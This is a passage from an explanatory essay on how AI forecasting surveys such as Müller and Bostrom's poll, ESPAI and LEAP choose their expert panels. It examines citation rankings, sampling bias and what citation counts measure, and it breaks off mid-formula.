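# Citation rankings and expert panels in AI forecasting

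## What is an expert panel, and what does a citation ranking do to it?

In forecasting, an expert panel is the group of people who answer a survey about the future because its organisers regard them as experts on the subject. Some panels answer only once, while others answer new questions for years. Organisations that study artificial intelligence (AI) use panels to estimate when machines will reach particular abilities, how fast businesses will adopt them and how likely serious harm is. The organisers of several surveys have chosen at least some of the people to invite from a citation ranking, which lists researchers in order of how often other scholarly papers cite their work. They invite researchers from the top of the list down to some cut-off.

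Choosing a panel by citations is quick and looks impartial, but it also determines who gets to answer. Whose judgement reaches the reader of the forecast, and whose is left out?

### Why forecasters ask people at all

Weather forecasters can check a model against the next day's weather, but nobody can do the same for forecasts of AI systems as capable as people. Policymakers often face such gaps, and Colson and Cooke observe in *Expert Elicitation* that they then add expert judgement to whatever data and models they have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, describes the methods for forecasting human-level AI as immature. Too few forecasts have come due for anyone to check their accuracy, and few outsiders have tested the influential models.

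Researchers call the careful collection of such judgements expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan defends it for decisions that must be made before the necessary science is done, but warns against using it as a cheap replacement for that science.

Expert forecasts are used to inform decision-makers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from their 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues quote both the date and the shift in the first paragraph of a summary for decision-makers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated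 survey targets the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

Morgan cautions that on some topics people know a great deal and still cannot predict, and he is more doubtful the more outcomes depend on individual and social behaviour. His doubt applies to much of AI's future, which depends on investment, law and public reaction. Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting".

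### How a survey loses people

Survey researchers call the list from which organisers draw their invitations the sampling frame. Coverage error arises when relevant people are missing from that list. Non-response bias arises when the invitees who reply differ from those who don't.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 senior and 800 junior, and a survey asks whether some milestone will arrive by 2035. Fifty seniors and 400 juniors think it will, so the true share of "yes" in the field is 45 per cent. Now suppose the 250 most cited people are the 200 seniors and 50 juniors, and that those 50 juniors split evenly, as juniors do overall.

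| People on the list | People who reply | "Yes" among the replies |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Everyone | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| The 250 most cited | Everyone | 75 of 250 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 40% of those who think "yes", 20% of those who think "no" | 180 of 290 (62%) |
| The 250 most cited | 40% of those who think "yes", 20% of those who think "no" | 30 of 65 (46%) |

The second row shows only coverage error. Everyone invited replied, but the result is still 15 points too low because 750 people were never invited. The third row shows only non-response bias. The list is perfect, but people who expect the milestone find the survey more interesting and reply twice as often. A low response rate does not bias the result by itself. If a fifth of each group had replied, the count would have been 90 to 110, which is again 45 per cent. In the last row, both errors occur and happen to cancel, so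 the result is almost exactly right.

Organisers know who was on their list, so they may be able to spot non-response bias by comparing the region, seniority or citations of people who replied with those of people who didn't. Grace and colleagues did this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. However, this check only covers recorded traits, and the trait that matters in the invented example is opinion, which no list contains.

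Coverage error is harder to detect from a panel's own data, because the missing people don't appear in it. Measuring it requires independent information about the make-up of the whole field, which nobody has for AI. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on its survey of AI experts explains that Pew can weight a public poll to match the known make-up of the American adult population, but found no definitive source on the make-up of AI experts. Pew therefore left the expert results unweighted and says they represent only the experts who responded.

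### Who counts as an expert

Organisers define an expert in five main ways, and they often combine several.

Citation rank is the easiest way to choose an expert panel. Anyone with the same database can repeat the selection, and the organisers cannot easily add their friends. But researchers need time to accumulate citations. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, selecting people by conventional markers of reputation often skews a group towards older people, and often towards men.

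Selecting everyone who published at certain conferences or in certain journals in a given period gives a much larger group, and is how Grace and colleagues reached thousands of people. This method gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out anyone who spent that period on unpublished work inside a company.

Defining experts by job or institution includes those unpublished people, along with officials and policy staff. The organisers must then decide which employers and roles qualify, and two reasonable teams could produce quite different lists.

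Nomination by peers uses knowledge that no database holds, because insiders often know who understands a problem best. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 specialists, mostly in health, ecology and biosecurity, at six workshops. Participants rated their own expertise and one another's, then answered five to ten factual questions with known answers. They agreed closely about who was expert, and self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85. But the ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between people's status and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, and none of the six figures was statistically significant. Five of them lean slightly towards better-regarded people being more accurate, and groups of 13 to 25 are too small to rule out a modest link. The experiment does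 rule out treating reputation as a dependable stand-in for accuracy.

The last way to define an expert is by accuracy. Organisers can test candidates on questions with known answers and keep those who do well, or give them more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were very accurate, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Only this definition directly tests the ability to forecast. But the tournaments were about geopolitics, and Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, because it is a single event that has not happened yet.

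In practice, "expert" can cover almost any mixture of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people in 37 countries, found participants through a database, peer nominations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks, then asked for either two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers might one day have minds, calls all 67 participants experts "for simplicity", but adds that some were not specialists in the subject.

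### Describing a profession and predicting an event

Whether a panel is good depends on its purpose, and forecasting surveys tend to conflate two purposes. If a panel is meant to describe what a profession believes, it should give the same answer the organisers would have got by asking everyone in the profession. A panel meant to produce an accurate forecast can be judged only by what happens.

In the invented field, 45 per cent correctly describes the field's opinion, whether or not the milestone has arrived by 2035. If the organisers had published the "yes" share as a probability and the milestone then failed to arrive, the 250 most cited people, at 30 per cent, would have given a better forecast than the whole field while badly misdescribing its opinion. If the milestone had arrived, their forecast would have been worse as well.

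To describe a profession, organisers need a complete list of its members, a random sample of that list and replies from all sorts of people. To predict, they don't need a representative panel if they have some way to find good judges. With one narrow exception, though, the group's average after discussion in the Burgman workshops did about as well as the best-regarded member or better, which is a reason to use broad panels even when accuracy is the only goal.

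Morgan, who works mainly on climate and energy, has a variant of the second purpose. He wants the range of responsible expert opinion, so he takes care to include people from every major school of thought, however small, and he generally prefers to show their answers side by side instead of averaging them. A school with thirty members in a field of a thousand would get a seat on his panel, but under a citation cut-off it would get one only if one of its members had enough citations.

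A citation ranking is plainly suitable for one purpose. If a minister wants to know what the best-known scientists think, the ranking is a reasonable list of those scientists. A reader who takes the panel's answers for the opinion of AI researchers in general is assuming that the most cited researchers think like the rest, and a reader who takes them for the most likely outcome is assuming that the most cited researchers forecast better than those below the cut-off.

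### What it means to be an expert

Philosophers have long worked on a version of the organisers' problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject directly can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another. He distinguishes real experts, who have many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, from reputational experts, who are widely believed to have both, whether or not they do.

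Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A citation count fits best under appraisal, since it adds up the attention of many other researchers and so bears mainly on reputation. On bias, he cites research finding that 38 per cent of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of studies sponsored by drug companies.

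His treatment of agreement matters most for panels, because a panel's authority rests so heavily on numbers. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who starts at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent on hearing that this expert believes it. A second expert, equally reliable and working independently, multiplies the odds by four again and takes the novice to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert simply follows the first, and would have done so whether the claim was true or false, the multiplier is one and the novice should stay at 80. In symbols, with X and Y for the two experts' beliefs in a claim H, the second opinion contributes the ratio

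P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H),

and it counts for something only when that ratio exceeds one.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The practical worry remains in a weaker form. A hundred researchers who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers may hold far fewer than a hundred separate opinions, and a citation ranking does not show how many.

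Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because laypeople can check some predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who couldn't follow the calculations. This method works for AI questions that will be settled within a year or two, but much less well for those set decades ahead.

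In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. A reviewer in American Scientist describes the second as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The reviewer's model case is Collins, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and could discuss their work but not do it. *On interactional expertise* criticizes the idea as too loose because it puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same footing.

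Collins and Evans do not use qualifications to separate experts from everyone else. Their main example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the grazing. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew more than the government's scientists about how their animals grazed and how rain moved over the fells. The scientists were reluctant to listen. By the same reasoning, scientists speaking outside their own specialism have no more technical standing than other citizens. They may also be too sure of themselves. Collins and Evans hold that in an ongoing dispute the most certain scientists tend to be those one step removed from it, who hear the results without the arguments behind them.

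A researcher widely cited for work on image recognition has contributory expertise in that field, but many questions on an AI survey concern something else, such as whether companies will replace their staff or whether a future system will deceive the people testing it. Collins and Evans describe a middle case, called referred expertise. Someone who has done original work in one science can manage a project in a neighbouring one better than an outsider, because they know from experience what making a contribution involves. A defender of citation-based panels could argue that leading AI researchers have referred expertise across most of the survey. This is plausible for questions close to their own work, but less plausible the closer the questions come to economics, politics or the behaviour of systems unlike those they built.

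## How have AI forecasting surveys chosen their experts?

Early polls about the future of AI mostly surveyed people attending a particular event. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe several in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In 2006, the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth College used wireless voting devices to ask attendees for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. That group gave even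 odds that machines would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

The two conferences drew different audiences, which probably affected the answers. The Dartmouth meeting brought together all the living participants of the 1956 workshop that founded the field, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians, while the other conference attracted people who were trying to build AGI. The difference in audience can't explain the whole gap, though, because the questions also differed.

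### The hundred most cited authors

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, asked four separate groups the same questions and published the answers side by side. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked each respondent for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine existed.

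Two of the groups were audiences at the surveyors' own events. The first was at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised and where many participants were sceptical of claims about easy progress. The second was at two linked AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third group was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.

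The two philosophers took the fourth group from a citation ranking. In May 2013 they looked up the "top authors in artificial intelligence" in Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly papers, and sorted them by citations over all years. They removed authors who had died, continued down the list until they had 100 living ones, and searched the web for their professional email addresses. The presence of dead authors near the top suggests that lifetime citation counts favor older researchers. The philosophers describe the group as senior, older than the average academic and strongly American.

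| Group | Answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
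| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The years in the table are medians. The most cited authors gave the same 50 per cent date as the Greek researchers, who faced no citation cut-off, and differed from the philosophers by only two years. The AGI audience's date was ten years earlier. These comparisons show little about whether citation ranking changes a timeline, because the groups are very small and their members disagreed widely. Among the 29 most cited authors who replied, the standard deviation of the 50 per cent date was 110 years, which gives their average a standard error of about 20 years. A few answers in the very distant future account for much of that spread and affect the median less, but 29 replies are still too few to tell a ten-year difference from chance.

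The groups differ more clearly on what happens after AI reaches the human level. The AGI audience gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors did. The AGI audience also gave a median probability of 90 per cent that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level, while the most cited authors gave 50 per cent. Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference over outcomes to a contrast between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they count the AGI audience as theoretical after explaining a few pages earlier that the vast majority of its members do technical work. Commitment to general AI as a goal, which they also report, distinguishes the groups better. Forty-six per cent of the AGI audience thought that copying a whole brain into a computer could contribute to human-level AI, and none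 of the most cited authors did.

A group that replies at a high rate can strongly influence a poll's combined result. The AGI audience made up 20 per cent of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who answered. The overall median date was 2040, the same as that group's median, while the other three groups gave 2048 or later. A plain average of the four group medians would be 2047. People who quote the poll usually want one number, and that number depends heavily on the decision to pool the answers.

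Müller and Bostrom also worried that many sceptics might have ignored the survey because they thought it was biased, which would make the forecast dates too early. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known philosophical critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused in writing: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 17 of them from the most cited list, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The two from the most cited list put the 50 per cent date at about 2025 on average, far earlier than the rest of their group. This is only weak evidence against the worry, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledge.

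The organisers told the top 100 in their invitation that the exercise would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered, but 71 did not. The list was a reasonable picture of who had the most citations in 2013, but nobody knows how the 29 who answered differed from the rest. The organisers also wrote that they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

### Everyone who published at the leading conferences

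A survey can avoid ranking people by inviting everyone who met some criterion in a given period. For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times, the criterion is publication. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

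For the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published peer-reviewed work at these venues in the previous year. The 2023 invitations therefore went to students whose first paper appeared there in 2022, but not to well-known professors who had published nothing at the six venues that year. Citations played no part in the selection, but reputation still had an indirect influence, because someone had to decide which venues counted as the top ones.

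The organisers found 20,066 addresses for the 2023 round, and 2,778 people responded. That is just under 14 per cent, but the organisers report a response rate of 15 per cent, so they must have used a smaller base, probably one that excluded addresses that no longer worked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods defends the rate by comparing it with a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 per cent but also that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate nearer 10 per cent.

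Changing the list of venues partway through a survey series can shift the results in a way that looks like a change of opinion. The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the same round that the organisers expanded the list from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the four new venues with those from the original two and found similar opinions, so the wider list is unlikely to have caused the shift. The launch of ChatGPT and the wave of public argument about AI that year are a more likely explanation.

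To keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they replied, the organisers wrote to each one individually, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid some 2,000 people about $50 each. Their check on non-respondents found generally similar reply rates, with two exceptions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so the distortion is small. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84 per cent of the overall rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so if they had replied at the overall rate, the survey's forecasts would have been slightly earlier and its probabilities of disaster slightly higher.

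Critics more often suspect that people already alarmed about AI are more likely to fill in the survey. The AI Impacts team gives two reasons to doubt this. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about human extinction. And among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample.

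The second check is persuasive evidence against the suspicion that a bloc of worried researchers accounts for the headline result. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some researchers, like Dreyfus, thought a lot about the subject, found it foolish and declined for that reason. AI Impacts knows of a few such refusals, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might make up a tenth of non-respondents. The defence also comes from the people who ran the survey, though they publish enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning.

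To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of questions, so some forecasts rest on far fewer people than the survey's total. The 2047 date is based on answers from 1,714 people, the forecast for the automation of all occupations on 774, and the forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry, on about 250 each. Because the questions were assigned at random, the smaller groups are still fair samples of the respondents, but their forecasts are noisier.

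Random assignment also let Grace and colleagues measure how much the wording matters, and the effect is large. They asked some respondents for the year at which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The even-chance date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. In the 2012–13 poll, by comparison, the earliest and latest groups' dates were ten years apart. Choosing different experts may well change a forecast, but a reader comparing two surveys should check the questions before attributing a difference to the panel. The 2012–13 poll asked about machines doing "most professions" as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than ESPAI's standard of doing every task better and more cheaply,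 so a later date in ESPAI need not mean that its respondents were more cautious.

ESPAI's 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them as people who had published at top AI venues, as in earlier rounds, and sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The page also calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents. The drop could come from a shorter list, which would raise the question of who was left off, or from a lower response rate, perhaps because some people had tired of a survey they had already taken.

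### LEAP's computer scientists

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted fewer people and more of their time. It launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, and by that November the panel had 339 experts, who answer new questions every month. The list of people it wanted, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, begins with "top-cited AI and ML scientists" and goes on to prominent economists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential policy experts. Each group needed its own method of selection. For the computer scientists, the institute's staff built a list in stages:

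1. From OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works and their citations, they took papers published since 2012 on a chosen set of AI topics, and kept those with at least 30 citations.
2. They ranked the authors of these papers by citations and took the top 200.
3. They added 100 early- and mid-career authors, ranked by citations adjusted for the length of their careers.
4. They added the first authors of the conference papers that reviewers had rated most highly.
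5. They added further people later, some of them on the recommendation of others. A recommended person who fitted none of the other categories needed more than 1,000 citations, or more than 300 if they were a student or a postdoctoral researcher.

The second stage alone would have produced a list close to Müller and Bostrom's top 100, except that the 2012 starting date leaves out older work. The third stage partly corrects for age. If it simply divided citations by years of publishing, a researcher with 3,000 citations after six years would score 500 and rank above one with 9,000 after thirty years, who would score 300. The fourth stage doesn't need citations, because reviewers have already judged the paper by the time it appears. It also favours younger people, since the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the student or junior researcher who did most of the work.

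The final stage, recommendations, also depended on citations. Recommendations are the natural way to find people whom a database misses, such as someone respected for work that few academics cite. But under the institute's rule, a recommended person outside the other categories also had to meet a threshold of a thousand citations, which is a lot for anyone who has spent their career on unpublished work or in a small subfield.

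Of the 719 computer scientists on this list, 61 took part (about 8.5 per cent). The rate was much lower than the 29 per cent for the 2012–13 top 100, but taking part required much more time. Müller and Bostrom asked for a few minutes, and ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, whereas LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and had agreed to return the next month. Few senior scientists have that much time, and those who find it probably care more than most about forecasting, AI's effects, or both.

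The final group contained 76 computer scientists, with a median of 7,100 citations. Only ten of them were among the 200 top-cited authors, so the panel differs from the one the institute set out to recruit. It is somewhat wrong to describe LEAP as a panel of the field's most famous names, as readers are likely to see it described. The other likely description, a cross-section of working AI researchers, is also somewhat wrong, since the panel's typical computer scientist has seven times as many citations as the institute's threshold for a recommended outsider.

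The top 200 list supplied only about an eighth of the computer scientists, so the objection that its members are too old or too academic applies only to that share. The steps that brought in the other seven-eighths deserve more attention, as does the reason only one in twenty top-cited authors agreed to take part. If people willing to spend most of an hour each month on a survey tend to hold particular views about AI, their selection biases the results, and a better ranking would not remove that bias.

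Which experts answer matters a good deal to the forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation in forecasts on questions where people could express a range, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. But the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, so most of the disagreement was within these groups. Replacing some economists with computer scientists would probably change the median little, but choosing different computer scientists might shift it. With only 76 computer scientists, the institute would struggle to detect any but a large effect.

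Computer scientists make up a little over a fifth of LEAP's experts. The institute recruited the other groups by different routes, and recruited fewer staff from AI companies than it aimed to. It also asks a sample of the public and a group of superforecasters the same questions. The superforecasters largely agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

### Broad surveys of the profession

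Pew Research Center and a group at University College London (UCL) were more interested in researchers' opinions than in forecast dates. Pew's 2025 report on American attitudes to AI compared the public with 1,013 experts living in the United States. Pew found these experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, without using citations. Its conference list resembles ESPAI's, but Pew included people who had presented as well as people who had published papers, and it surveyed experts in only one country. The problem that led Pew to leave its answers unweighted also affects ESPAI, though it is less severe there. ESPAI's organisers can check the replies against their own list, but a list of conference authors is only a substitute for the whole profession.

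The UCL survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, is the largest here. More than 4,000 researchers from universities, companies and governments in over 90 countries answered it. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices matched what researchers in general believe. The response rate was 4 per cent, which implies that the team approached about 100,000 people.

AI Impacts criticises more than the survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues chose the survey population themselves in a way that AI Impacts calls "not transparent", appear to have discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and seem to report no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is a competitor, but these complaints are reasonable. A low response rate doesn't prove bias, as the arithmetic of the invented field showed, but at 4 per cent a small difference between camps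 in their enthusiasm for answering can change the result substantially. Without a check on the people who didn't answer, we can't tell whether it did.

The two surveys have also left readers with opposite impressions. ESPAI is best known for its median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something as bad. The headline of UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". The panels differ, but the questions differ more. The UCL team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", while ESPAI asked respondents to put a probability on a named catastrophe. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5 per cent chance and name misinformation as their greatest worry, so the two results would be compatible even if the same people had given both.

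The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also says it values the answers for what they reveal about the people closest to the technology, who have the most influence over its direction, and not for their predictive power. For describing a profession, a list of more than 4,000 people who weren't selected by citations is a sensible starting point, despite the doubts about who replied.

### A majority without a sampling frame

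Most people learn about these surveys from headlines, which leave out how the surveys were designed. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

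Whether it is such a sign depends on how the organisers found their researchers, and the summary identifies neither the survey nor its list. If they sent a neutral invitation to every recent author at the main conferences, a majority would be a striking finding about the profession. If they recruited through safety workshops or the signatories of an open letter, the same majority would come largely from campaigners. The response rate matters as much. At ESPAI's 15 per cent, a bare majority of respondents is less than 8 per cent of the people invited. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions that many researchers would want to separate. Sandle's figure describes the people who answered, and it should not be compared with the designs below until its sampling frame is known.

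In the table, the number of invitations for O'Donovan and colleagues is an estimate from their response rate.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Role of citations | Invited | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, three groups | Conference audiences and a Greek professional association | None | 449 | 141 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013, top 100 | Living authors at the head of Microsoft Academic Search's AI ranking | Sole criterion | 100 | 29 |
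| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two conferences | None | — | 352 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at two conferences | None | — | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | None | 20,066 | 2,778 |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | None | — | 1,580 |
| LEAP, computer scientists | Top-cited authors, career-adjusted ranking, first authors of highly rated papers, later additions | Main criterion, and a threshold for some recommended people | 719 | 61 (final group 76) |
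| Pew 2025 | Authors and presenters at AI conferences, United States only | None | — | 1,013 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Researchers in more than 90 countries, chosen by the team | Unclear | About 100,000 | More than 4,000 |

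## What do citation counts measure, and how unequally are they spread?

Müller and Bostrom's list of 100 authors and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's list of computer scientists are based on citation counts. A citation is an entry in a paper's list of references. It shows that the paper's authors thought the cited work worth listing, but not why. They may be building on its main idea, using its software or dataset, pointing readers to it as a survey of the subject, or arguing that it is wrong.

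*Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) reviews decades of research on what citation counts measure. Authors leave out some work that influenced them and cite some that did not. Some very successful ideas stop drawing citations because everyone takes them for granted. Economists, for example, write "Nash equilibrium" without citing Nash. Still, Traag cites a finding that highly cited papers are more likely than others to have influenced the papers that cite them.

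In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became the first person with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. More than 105,000 of them are to a 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training one neural network to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. Another of his most cited papers is a review of deep learning in *Nature*, written with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. A citation to the review, which summarised a field, counts the same as a citation to the 2014 paper, which introduced a method.

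The 2014 paper also has eight authors, and the usual counting method credits each of them with every citation. Its 105,000 citations therefore add about 840,000 to their combined personal totals. Papers with several authors also draw more citations on average, so people in large teams benefit from both effects. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that some well-connected co-authors contribute little to the papers that carry their names.

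### How unequal the counts are

In 1965 Derek de Solla Price studied an early edition of the Science Citation Index and found, as Traag recounts, that only 1 per cent of cited papers received six or more citations in a year. Per Seglen later warned that citations are also uneven within journals, so a journal's average describes few of its articles. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping*, which revisits his work with newer data, found that the less cited half of a journal's articles received roughly 20 per cent of its citations. Citations are even more unequal in research on bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) collected 692 papers on the subject and found a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. The mean is about ten times the median because a few papers received most of the citations.

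Researchers' citation totals are also very unequal, and they became more so until at least 2015. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen followed about four million authors and 26 million articles. They found that the most cited 1 per cent of authors received 14 per cent of all citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015, according to Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*. The rise has no settled explanation, but Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) notes that it coincided with more collaboration and longer author lists. When every coauthor gets full credit for a paper's citations, longer lists alone could raise the top authors' share, even if readers spread their attention across papers as before.

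The sample covered 118 disciplines in the natural and medical sciences, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*, so its findings may not hold for AI. Newer figures for computer science come from *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 7.18 million papers from 1990 to 2025. It measures the inequality of each year's citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has everything. The coefficient was about 0.60 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

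*Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023), a large study, compared only authors who had started publishing in the same year. It found that inequality fell across the groups that started between 1986 and 2003, then rose again among later starters. This can be consistent with the elite's growing share in Nielsen and Andersen's study, because their population mixes generations. Part of that growth may reflect a widening gap between established scientists and newcomers, and career length strongly affects any lifetime count. Sun and colleagues also kept only authors who published in both halves of their first decade, about a fifth of the total, which removes many people with few citations.

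### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition tends to go to those who already have it. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that promises more to whoever already has. Price turned the idea into a model in which each new paper cites a fixed number of older ones, and the chance of citing an older paper is proportional to the citations it already has. A paper that gets an early lead by luck tends to keep it, and the model produces the same kind of lopsided distribution that Price had found in the data.

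Real data can look as though early citations attract later ones even when they don't, as Traag explains. Suppose one paper is so useful that it draws ten citations every year, and another draws one. After five years they have 50 and 5. In the sixth year the first again gains ten times as many as the second. These gains are proportional to the past counts, but only because each paper kept its own constant rate, which the counts did not influence.

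Better evidence comes from cases where the attention a paper received changed but the work did not. Traag describes a study that used a three-month period when the *New York Times* was not published but its staff kept choosing medical papers to cover. Papers that the newspaper featured received 73 per cent more citations, and the comparison with papers chosen during the stoppage suggests that publicity was responsible. Researchers have also found that when the same article appeared in two journals, the copy in the more highly cited journal usually drew more citations.

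Jie and colleagues studied 17,942 AI papers from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They predicted citations from each paper's content, which they captured with a language model, then added measures of how well connected its authors were through past collaborations. Adding these measures reduced the prediction error by only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent. Some of that gain may reflect quality that a summary of the text doesn't reveal, since good researchers attract collaborators. Citation counts in AI probably reward being well connected to some extent, but the study gives no reason to think that this reward dominates.

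### What a cut at the top 200 selects

Statisticians often describe citation counts by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. The width of that bell curve is σ, and it determines the inequality. The top fraction p of the population holds this share of all citations:

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − σ)

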